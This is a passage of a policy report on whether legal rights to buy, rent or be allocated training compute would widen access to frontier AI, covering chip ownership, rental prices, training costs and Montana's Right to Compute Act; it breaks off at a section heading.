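# Whether a legal right to buy or rent training compute would widen or narrow access to frontier AI

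## Training compute, who owns it, and four kinds of legal right to it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and the chips that supply it. During training, computers process a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Training and inference for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, both take enormous numbers of chips, and a few companies own most of them.

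In the 2020s, lawmakers and scholars began to treat compute as something people and companies could have a right to access, but they meant different things by this. Montana's legislature limited what government may do to people who own or use compute. Other proposals would require cloud companies to serve all customers on equal terms, or chip sellers to offer their chips to domestic buyers first. Public programs provide compute free or at a discount. Whether any of these measures would let more people build frontier models depends as much on how compute is built, owned and sold as on the wording of the law.

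### Chips, clusters and FLOP

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others first designed to draw images but which also suit the repetitive arithmetic of AI. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, called TPU and Trainium. Developers measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Customers usually rent chips by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour.

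One GPU-hour on Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, yields about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. The chip can do about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but a well-run job gets perhaps 40% of that maximum because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. A training run of 10^25 FLOP, around half the usual estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would therefore need about 7 million GPU-hours. That would take one chip almost 800 years, a thousand chips about nine and a half months, and ten thousand chips about four weeks.

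Not just any ten thousand chips would do, partly because of memory. During training, the chips must hold every parameter, a correction for each, and the running averages that the training method keeps, which commonly takes 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so two hundred of them could barely hold all this, and they would have to work as one machine.

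The bigger problem is the amount of data that chips must exchange during training. In each training step, groups of chips work on separate slices of the training data and calculate how the model's parameters should change. The groups then exchange and average their corrections, and in the standard method none of them can begin the next step until the exchange is over. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes per correction, each group has about 200 gigabytes to send. That takes four seconds over a link of 400 gigabits a second, which is typical for each chip in an H100 cluster. Over a one-gigabit office line it takes 27 minutes, so the exchanges for 100,000 steps would take about five years. Real systems split up the traffic and overlap it with calculation, but the office line is still 400 times slower.

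A training cluster is therefore a large set of chips with fast networking, all available at the same time and in one place (or a few places joined by dedicated lines). Some training methods relax the need for fast links between all the chips. With DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, distant groups of chips exchange corrections only once every few hundred steps, though each group still needs fast links inside it.

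Inference is less demanding, because a single answer occupies only a few chips and the next answer can come from a different building. In December 2026 SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, was looking to rent outside chips to run its Grok models so that it could use its own Colossus 2 data centre only for training, according to *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. A legal right that delivered ten thousand scattered chips would therefore help a company that serves a model but do little for a company that wants to train a large model.

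### Who owns compute and who uses it

The five hyperscalers, the very large cloud and internet companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Both figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, mostly in TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad.

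The H100-equivalent is a unit for comparing the computing power of different chips. Epoch AI takes a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations from its specification sheet, divides it by the H100's, and multiplies by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure leaves out networking, so a million H100-equivalents spread over a thousand sites count the same as a million on one campus. The ownership estimates also rely on company disclosures and analysts' guesses, and a significant minority of the chips is categorized as "Other".

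The amount of compute a developer owns can differ greatly from the amount it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the hardware they train on. Google and Meta own vast fleets of chips, but their AI laboratories get only part of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

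| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, plus some rented |
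| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that the order of the top two is close to a guess. OpenAI's figure is the best supported because the company has published the electrical capacity of its data centres, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, that is about seventeen times as much computing power in two years. Around half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to research and training, and the rest served users. If 2024 is a guide, experiments used more of the research and training half than final training runs did. A developer that secured just enough chips for one final run would therefore still lack most of the compute that the leading companies use to develop a model.

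The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that around 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, or 12 million if new chips take six months to install instead of three. The five developers' share is 38% of the higher figure and a little over half of the lower. The rest goes to smaller model developers, to running open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), and to many uses unrelated to frontier AI, such as choosing what appears in an Instagram feed.

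That remainder may shrink because OpenAI and Anthropic, which together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, were both growing faster than the industry. In a deliberately naive illustration from Epoch AI, two companies that start at 20% and grow a third faster than the world total each year hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

The difference between owning compute and using it matters for any law that puts duties on sellers. Such a law would protect OpenAI and Anthropic as customers, since they rent almost all their compute. It would be hard to apply to Meta, which owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 but has no cloud business. A rule that sellers must treat their customers alike, for example, would not affect Meta because it has no compute customers. Some suppliers also compete with the companies they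 supply. Google rents chips to Anthropic while training rival models, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

### How compute is sold

Besides the hyperscalers, there are smaller cloud companies known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, that earn most of their money by renting out AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (spring 2026) divides the rental market by contract length. SemiAnalysis is a chip research firm that also brokers some rental deals, so it has both first-hand knowledge of the market and a commercial interest in it.

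The shortest rentals last less than three months. On-demand customers pay a posted hourly price and can leave when they like. Spot customers rent whatever chips are idle, and the provider can usually take them back. Providers rarely change their on-demand prices, so when demand rises, the chips run out before the price changes. Availability is therefore a better guide to this part of the market than price.

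Reserved capacity gives the customer a fixed number of chips for a fixed period. The period can be short, as with the prepaid "Capacity Blocks" sold by Amazon's cloud arm. An October 2026 update to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists these at $5.97 per H100-hour. More often, the customer negotiates a contract lasting three months to three years. Smaller AI laboratories and companies that build products on AI do most of their renting through reserved capacity, and sellers typically want about a quarter of the price in advance.

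AI laboratories dominate four- to five-year contracts. A single deal covers 50 or 100 megawatts or more, about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and the customer often has a say in the cluster's design. Neoclouds like these deals because banks will lend against five years of promised income. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs as the customer and resells the compute to an AI laboratory, which gives the neocloud a customer more likely to pay and so lowers its borrowing costs. A startup with eighteen months of funding cannot offer lenders the same assurance of long-term income.

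Long contracts do not always come with a discount, either. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April, citing figures from the data company Silicon Data, that some buyers were paying more than the on-demand rate to secure chips for later.

For most of 2026, long contracts took nearly all new supply. The market for rentals of under three years almost stopped because sellers had already committed the new chips for up to five years, according to SemiAnalysis data reported by 凤凰网. SemiAnalysis reported in spring that half of the providers it asked for a small order of 64 H100s or H200s had none left, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. A right to equal treatment does little for buyers when sellers have no uncommitted chips, unless the law also reopens existing contracts.

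### What it costs

SemiAnalysis treats the price of a one-year H100 contract as the one most sensitive to shortage. That price fell to $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025, then rose almost 40% to $2.35 by March 2026. Demand for coding agents and open-weight models drove much of the rise. Memory chips also became so expensive that some operators delayed buying servers, which limited supply.

Those figures are midpoints. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* also gives the range covering the middle half of prices, and its figures go back to the 2023 shortage, when one-year contracts cost $2.70–3.40. H100 prices in spring 2026 were therefore high by recent standards but not a record. Later figures come from other indexes that measure different things, so the rows below are not one continuous series.

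| Date | What was rented | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | H100, one-year contract | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | H100, one-year contract | $2.10–2.70 |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100, actual neocloud transactions | $2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | H100, median advertised price | $3.53 |
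| Early December 2026 | B200 (newer chip), by the hour | $6.62 or $8.92, depending on the index |

H100 rents fell in late May after jumping earlier that month, according to *Nvidia GPU Rental Market* (Miller, 2026), which used an index that the firm Ornn builds from actual trades. But by October the transaction price was $2.74 an hour (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). That was above the whole April range for one-year contracts, though the change of index may explain part of the gap. The advertised median was another 79 cents higher, which shows that list prices are a poor measure of what customers pay.

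Evidence on the supply of compute from the last weeks of 2026 is mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. Contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of those contracts, according to SemiAnalysis data reported by 凤凰网. SpaceX cut its rents for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by up to about 35%, and Anthropic was reportedly not renewing its rental of some 50,000 older H200s, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). Yet hourly prices for the B200, also a Blackwell chip, had risen over three months, from $6.38 to $8.92 on Ornn's index and from $5.52 to $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's. Сизов (2026) cites these figures from TechCrunch in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*.

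Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says there are now two markets, an explanation that fits the physical demands of training. He says rents are falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without fast networking but still rising sharply for large clusters with fast networking. The investor Gavin Baker adds, in EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026), that companies looking for 1,024 or more GPUs cannot find enough even at prices above November's. Neither man is neutral, since SpaceX rents out large clusters and Baker was an early investor in Nvidia. But SpaceX's own rent cuts were for small clusters, as one would expect if Musk is right.

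The limited relief came from new supply and export policy. An Nvidia programme with several cloud partners is bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly on contracts of one to three years. SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to rent some of it out for short periods. A US export rule of November 2026 also freed about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had rented. 凤凰网 reports that buyers can now reserve up to 20,000 GB300s for use from February 2027 and have some room to bargain. If that holds up, smaller laboratories will have gained more access in one winter from new construction and the exclusion of foreign customers than any legal right of access has yet given them.

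### Four kinds of right

In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained in the *Yale Law Journal* that lawyers used the word "right" for several different legal relations and drew bad conclusions as a result. Three of his distinctions clarify the debate over a legal right to compute.

A liberty is the absence of a duty. Someone at liberty to train a model breaks no law by doing so, but nobody has to help. A claim is a right that someone else has a duty to honour. If a customer has a claim to 1,000 chips against a cloud company, the company does wrong by withholding them. An immunity protects a person's legal position from being changed by someone else. A person at liberty to own a data centre today may lose that liberty tomorrow if a regulator has the power to forbid data centres. If the person has an immunity, the regulator lacks that power.

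Freedom from restriction combines a liberty with an immunity. In most places people already had the liberty, because no law forbade them to own chips, so a statute adds only the immunity. That immunity is stronger in a constitution, which can bind the legislature, than in an ordinary statute, which mostly restrains agencies and local governments because the legislature can repeal it.

The other three rights are claims, and they differ in who owes what. The right to be served is a claim to the same treatment as other customers, modeled on the duty of common carriers, such as railways and telephone companies, to accept all customers on similar terms. The right to be served first is a claim to better treatment than someone else. The right to a share is a claim to a certain amount, regardless of what others receive.

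| Right | Who holds it | Who owes the duty | What counts as a breach | Real example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from restriction | Anyone who lawfully owns or uses compute | Government | A ban, cap or licence rule that goes beyond what the law permits | Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) |
| Right to be served | Any customer who accepts the seller's ordinary terms | Sellers of compute | Turning away or overcharging one customer for a reason that does not apply to all | Proposals to treat cloud companies as common carriers |
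| Right to be served first | A favoured class of buyers | Sellers of chips or compute | Selling to an outsider before making the offer to the favoured class | The proposed GAIN AI Act in the United States |
| Right to a share | Whoever qualifies under the scheme | The state or a public body | Withholding or cutting the promised amount | Nearest case: the US National AI Research Resource |

Some of the examples fit their row loosely. The National AI Research Resource gives compute to researchers whose applications it accepts, so an applicant has at most a claim to have the application properly considered. Under a priority rule, a seller may have to show an export regulator that it gave domestic buyers the first offer, but it may owe that duty only to the regulator. In that case, a domestic buyer benefits from the rule but cannot sue when the seller breaks it, and has no claim in Hohfeld's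 sense.

Suppose a startup wants to rent 1,000 H100s in one connected cluster for a year. That is 8.76 million GPU-hours, enough for a little over 10^25 FLOP. At the March 2026 price for a one-year rental, this would cost $20.6 million, up from $14.9 million five months earlier, with a quarter (about $5.1 million) due in advance. The startup can afford this, but the cloud company refuses to rent to it.

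The startup has no complaint under freedom from restriction, because no government intervened. The cloud company is free to sell or not. The right would matter if the county had banned the data centre or the state had capped the size of training runs.

Under the right to be served, whether a refusal is a breach depends on the reason for it. If 1,000 suitable chips stood idle and the cloud company turned the startup away because it competes with the company's own AI laboratory, the company clearly breached the right. If the whole site was already under a five-year contract to Anthropic, the company probably treated the startup as it would have treated any other customer that day. A rival startup that could not raise the $5.1 million would have no complaint either, as long as every customer had to pay a quarter up front.

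The effect of a right to be served first depends on who would otherwise get the chips. Suppose the startup is American and the rule favours American buyers. The startup can then get chips ahead of a customer abroad, but not ahead of OpenAI, which the rule also favours. A Canadian startup in the same position could be worse off than with no rule at all.

With a right to a share, the startup's claim is against the public body that runs the scheme, not the cloud company. If the startup is entitled to 100 chips, it gets them even if every cloud company in the country has turned it away. It is not entitled to the other 900, and with only a tenth of the cluster, a one-year training run takes ten years.

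## What access to frontier AI means and how much compute it takes

The startup that received 100 chips instead of 1,000 could not train its model quickly enough to be useful, but it could run or adapt a model that someone else had trained. Whether that counts as access to frontier AI depends on the kind of access a law is meant to provide. The four levels of access require anywhere from no compute to hundreds of millions of GPU-hours.

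### Four levels of access

The most basic form of access is using a frontier model through its developer. The model runs on the developer's chips, so the user needs only a phone. Developers charge businesses by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra launched in September 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That was two and a half times the current price of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The developer sets the price and the rules, and can close a user's account.

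Someone who runs an open-weight model avoids that dependence but needs enough chips to hold the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At two bytes per parameter, it would fill the memory of 70 H100s. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need 18, which would cost about $42 an hour, or $370,000 a year, at the March 2026 rent of $2.35 per GPU-hour. A university could afford that, and an individual can pay a hosting company by the token. Smaller open-weight models run on a home computer. Epoch AI, looking back on its 2025 research, concluded that whatever frontier models can do is likely to be widely available in models of this smaller kind in less than a year.

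Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is often cheap. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token of data. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or 30 GPU-hours, which cost $70 to rent. Failed attempts and data preparation add to the cost. Memory can be a bigger obstacle, since at 16 bytes per parameter the job needs at least 14 H100s. Methods such as LoRA, which Microsoft researchers published in 2021, reduce the memory needed by freezing the original parameters and training a small add-on.

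Having a model's parameters is not enough to make the next model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. To make the next model, an organisation has to train it from scratch, which takes a cluster, a very large body of data and people who know how to use both.

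### Three counts of who has access

A law can widen access for one group while narrowing it for another, so this report counts three groups separately. Frontier trainers are organisations that can train a model from scratch that is about as capable as the best on the market. Smaller trainers can train or fine-tune less capable models. Frontier users are the people and organisations that can use a frontier model, whoever trained it. A law widens access for a group if it makes the group larger than it would otherwise be, and narrows access if it makes the group smaller.

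About five developers train frontier models. Our World in Data, a research publisher that charts Epoch AI's records, reported in December 2026 that the seven largest known training runs all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. About half of the notable models in those records have no compute estimate, including many of the newest. Anthropic has no run in the top seven, but its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model on 3 December, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Adding Anthropic gives the five developers whose compute Epoch AI tracks. The count is approximate because Epoch AI knows little about the scale of Amazon's and Microsoft's own frontier projects, and because a slightly looser definition would include Moonshot, which is close in capability.

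Nobody has a good count of smaller trainers. Epoch AI projects how many notable models will pass various compute thresholds, but warns that at levels well below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, the number of published models could easily be four times its projection. There are even more fine-tuned models. Some smaller trainers are outside the AI industry. For example, Epoch AI lists a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco at roughly 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about half the usual estimate for GPT-4.

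Frontier users are by far the largest group. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone serves around one billion people. *To get AI right, it should be a right* (Lehane, 2025) reports that most of OpenAI's users were on free tiers in 2025. Free tiers do not always include the strongest model, so the number of frontier users is probably well below the number of people who use AI.

If a regulator took 10,000 chips from a leading developer and gave 100 each to 100 universities, the country might gain up to 100 organizations that train smaller models and lose one that trains frontier models. People who use frontier models would notice little at first, though the developer's next model might come late or cost more.

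### The cost of a frontier training run

The largest known training run is GPT-6 Astra's, at an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows the cost of renting GPUs for that run and some smaller ones, assuming 40% utilisation and $2.35 per GPU-hour.

| Training run | FLOP | H100 GPU-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^19 | 30 | $70 |
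| Small model from scratch | 10^23 | 70,000 | $165,000 |
| About half of GPT-4 (2023) | 10^25 | 7 million | $16.5 million |
| A large run of early 2025 | 10^26 | 70 million | $165 million |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9.4 × 10^26 | 660 million | $1.55 billion |

Astra's 660 million GPU-hours would keep 300,000 H100s, roughly the whole of SpaceX's Colossus 1, busy for three months.

These figures could be far off. OpenAI, like most leading developers, does not publish its training compute, so Epoch AI has to infer it from whatever is known about the hardware, training data, cost or test scores. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI's most confident estimates may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and its speculative ones by a factor of 31. Even if Astra's estimate were among the most confident, the true figure could be from 3 × 10^26 to almost 3 × 10^27.

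The rent is uncertain too. At 25% utilisation instead of 40%, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $264 million. But OpenAI trains on newer chips that do more computation per dollar than an H100, so Astra probably cost less than $1.55 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's own cost estimates, which spread the price of the hardware over its working life and add energy. By that method, the most expensive run up to July 2026, before Astra, cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4.

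The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so a fixed amount soon falls behind. According to Epoch AI, the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. If the trend holds, about 30 models will have passed that threshold by early 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A law guaranteeing an organisation 10^26 FLOP of training compute would have put that organisation at the frontier in early 2025, but by late 2026 the same amount would have been about a ninth of the compute used to train Astra.

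### Experiments cost more than the final run

Before the final run, developers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much this adds to compute spending. They used the research compute spending that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They estimated the FLOP used to train each model the companies had released, converted it to dollars at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, and compared the result with the disclosed totals. They also compared their results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

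| Developer | Research and training compute, one year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02, and falls to about 12% without the Hailuo family. The percentages are shares of spending, not FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

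A company planning a $165 million final run would need about $1.7 billion of research and training compute in total at OpenAI's ratio, or $730 million at MiniMax's. A right to enough chips for the final run alone would cover between a tenth and a quarter of the total. Spending on experiments can keep growing even when final runs do not. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, yet OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

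The leading developers' total spending, which includes serving users, is even larger. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Equal shares for everyone

If the world's AI compute were divided equally, each person would get about 21 GPU-hours a year, worth about $50 at $2.35 an hour. This assumes that the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, which companies had bought by the end of 2025, runs all year and is shared among 8.2 billion people. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 70 million GPU-hours, so about 3.3 million people would have to pool their shares for a full year.

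Those inputs are already old. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found in November 2026 that world compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate held throughout 2026, the stock would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The second column also uses the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
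| World AI compute, H100-equivalents | 20 million | 52 million |
| World population | 8.2 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Each person's share for a year | 21 GPU-hours | 55 GPU-hours |
| Value of the share | $50 | $150 |
| People needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 million | 1.3 million |
| People needed for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's | 31 million | 12 million |

Frontier training runs have been growing faster than each person's share of the world's compute. If training compute keeps rising 4.3-fold a year and the world's stock 2.6-fold, the number of people who would have to pool their shares for a frontier run will rise by about 65% a year. Those pooled shares would cover only the final run. Covering the experiments as well, at OpenAI's ratio, would raise the number of people needed from 3.3 million to 34 million.

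The calculation is generous because it counts every chip as available, including those now used to answer questions and rank social media posts. About a fifth of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were probably not yet running, and excluding them lowers the first share from 21 GPU-hours to 17. To finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months, the pool would also need a single cluster of about 32,000 H100s, and somebody would have to build it and decide what to train on it. Compute is in fact distributed very unequally. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people.

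A share is more useful for purposes other than frontier training. Two H100s for ten and a half hours are enough to fine-tune a model of 8 billion parameters on about 600 million tokens. Alternatively, the $50 would buy a million tokens of output from GPT-6 Astra, or about 750,000 words. Equal shares, as proposed under universal basic compute, could therefore let many more people train smaller models or use frontier ones. They would add a new developer of frontier models only if millions of people agreed to pool them.

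### Whether compute is what keeps others out

All four kinds of right to compute assume that a lack of compute stops more organisations from building advanced AI. Researchers first made that case about universities. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) cites two of the main studies. In the first, *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed examined about 171,000 papers from 57 computer science conferences. They found that after deep learning took off in 2012, large technology companies and elite universities published a growing share of AI research and crowded out lower-ranked universities. They attributed this to unequal access to computing power, which they called the compute divide.

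The second study, by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024, looked at the research that uses the most compute, especially on large general-purpose models. Academic-only teams had become rarer in this research, and academics increasingly worked with models that companies had trained and released. Besiroglu and colleagues were more concerned about who would check the models than about who would build them. Marciniak similarly argues that researchers can have full academic freedom in law and still be unable to investigate the systems that matter most.

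Both studies are good evidence of a divide, but weaker evidence that compute alone caused it. In those years, companies were also hiring professors away from universities at salaries few universities could match, and they had data that academics could not get. The studies also count publications, which don't directly measure who can build a competitive model.

Later events suggest that compute alone is not enough. At the end of 2025 Meta owned more AI compute than OpenAI rented, although it used much of it for advertising and social media feeds. Epoch AI still described Meta as trying to catch up, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, was offering researchers very large pay packages. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some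 observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' improved methods.

Developers with little compute have stayed close to the frontier. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI. Yet the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Raschka measured the gap for each open-weight model as the number of days since a public closed model first reached its score on a capability index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model is released. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

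Other methods give longer gaps between open and closed models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the average at four months for the first part of 2026, and Mozilla got 4.4 months from the length of tasks models can complete. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private figure may be closer to the truth. Raschka notes that developers of closed models may also have reached a given score privately before releasing anything.

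Even a ten-month gap would be short for companies with a tenth of the compute, but catching up is easier than leading. A follower can read the leaders' papers, study their models and skip experiments that others have already run. It can also train on a leading model's answers, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If followers use less compute on experiments, final training runs should make up a larger share of their total. That share was larger at MiniMax, but Z.ai's was close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

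The open-weight gap therefore shows that a company can match the frontier of a few months ago with far less compute than the leaders have, but not that it could take the lead. On Raschka's figures, no such company had done so by December 2026. Following the leaders is still expensive, since MiniMax and Z.ai each spent well over $100 million a year on research compute. Extra compute would probably most help a developer like Moonshot, which already knows how to train a strong model and could become a frontier trainer. Given the same chips, a university without that experience would more likely become a better-equipped smaller trainer. A well-funded follower that releases its weights may help frontier users more than any allocation of chips would.

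### A right to use AI

Some proposals that sound like a right to compute are about using models. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, proposed a "Right to AI" and compared AI to electricity and clean water. The right would give people useful, free AI tools. Lehane includes compute as the infrastructure for delivering AI to everyone, not as something people could claim for themselves. He excluded "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems".

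The proposal would suit OpenAI, which already has a free tier and would benefit from the faster planning approval for data centres that Lehane also asks for. Some of its terms could disadvantage OpenAI, such as letting users take their data and preferences to a competitor. But the article does not specify who would owe anyone a free tool, or what a person could do if it were withdrawn, so the "Right to AI" is not yet a claim in Hohfeld's sense, which requires a duty-holder.

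In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) go further and want the law to protect access to AI's output. They argue that because developers trained their models on knowledge the public produced, the public should not have to buy it back. They take public libraries as their example, and call the right intergenerational because they also want to leave enough energy for people not yet born. They expect companies to ration AI as demand outgrows the supply of energy and network capacity.

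Part of their case for rationing rests on a thought experiment in which 1.47 billion phones each send 60 AI requests a second, or 88 billion a second in total. That rate looks far too high as an average, even if apps send most of the requests without the owner noticing. The worry that demand will exceed supply does not depend on that rate, though. Customers already faced a milder shortage in spring 2026, when they found every H100 booked.

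A right to compute would not secure any of this. A company with 10,000 chips and a legal right to keep them still cannot run Claude Fable 5.2, because Anthropic does not release the weights. It can only use the model as a customer, on Anthropic's terms. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI offered the model first to a limited set of organisations and then, over the following days, to paying subscribers and developers. Marciniak writes that a provider's terms of service can restrict what research a customer may do and let the provider suspend the account. Even if a cloud company had to rent chips to everyone on equal terms, it would not have to let anyone use a particular model.

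The two kinds of right can conflict because training and inference draw on the same chips. A law that entitled everyone to free use of a strong model would shift compute from training to serving users, and a law that reserved chips for new developers would leave less for users. Crowcroft and colleagues openly accept the first trade-off. They want the law to limit AI development so that it stays within the available energy and leaves room for public access, which could mean less compute for a would-be frontier trainer.

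## Freedom from government restriction

Montana's legislature has limited government's power to restrict computing. Its *Right to Compute Act* (Senate Bill 212, 2025) was the first American statute to declare a right to compute. Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* links the act to the state's 2023 "right to mine" law, which protected cryptocurrency miners from local restrictions.

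### The text of Montana's act

The act opens with a finding that the rights to property and free expression in Montana's constitution include a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. Its operative provision requires any government restriction on people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

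The definition of computational resources covers any tools, systems or infrastructure, including analog ones, that help with any form of computing or any use of information. Its examples include sensors, software, networks and cryptography. A phone and a cluster of 300,000 chips both qualify.

The act binds the state, its agencies, counties, cities and towns. It covers their laws, ordinances, permits, tests and administrative practices if these restrict the "common or intended use" of a computational resource by its owner or the owner's invitees. That wording clearly protects someone who already has a computer, but less clearly protects a company that has not yet built its planned data centre. The words "infrastructure" and "permit" suggest that the company is covered, but the act protects the use of a resource, and an unbuilt data centre cannot yet be used.

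The operative sentence also describes the restrictions as infringing citizens' rights to property and free expression. If this describes all restrictions on compute, every one of them must pass the test. The wording may instead limit the test to restrictions that violate those rights, in which case a company must first prove a violation, and the constitution would already have protected the company. The opening finding applies the test to "any restrictions", which favours the broader reading.

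The only duty for AI users is to write a risk management policy after deploying an AI system that controls critical infrastructure. An earlier version of the bill would have required a way to shut such systems down.

### How the strict test works

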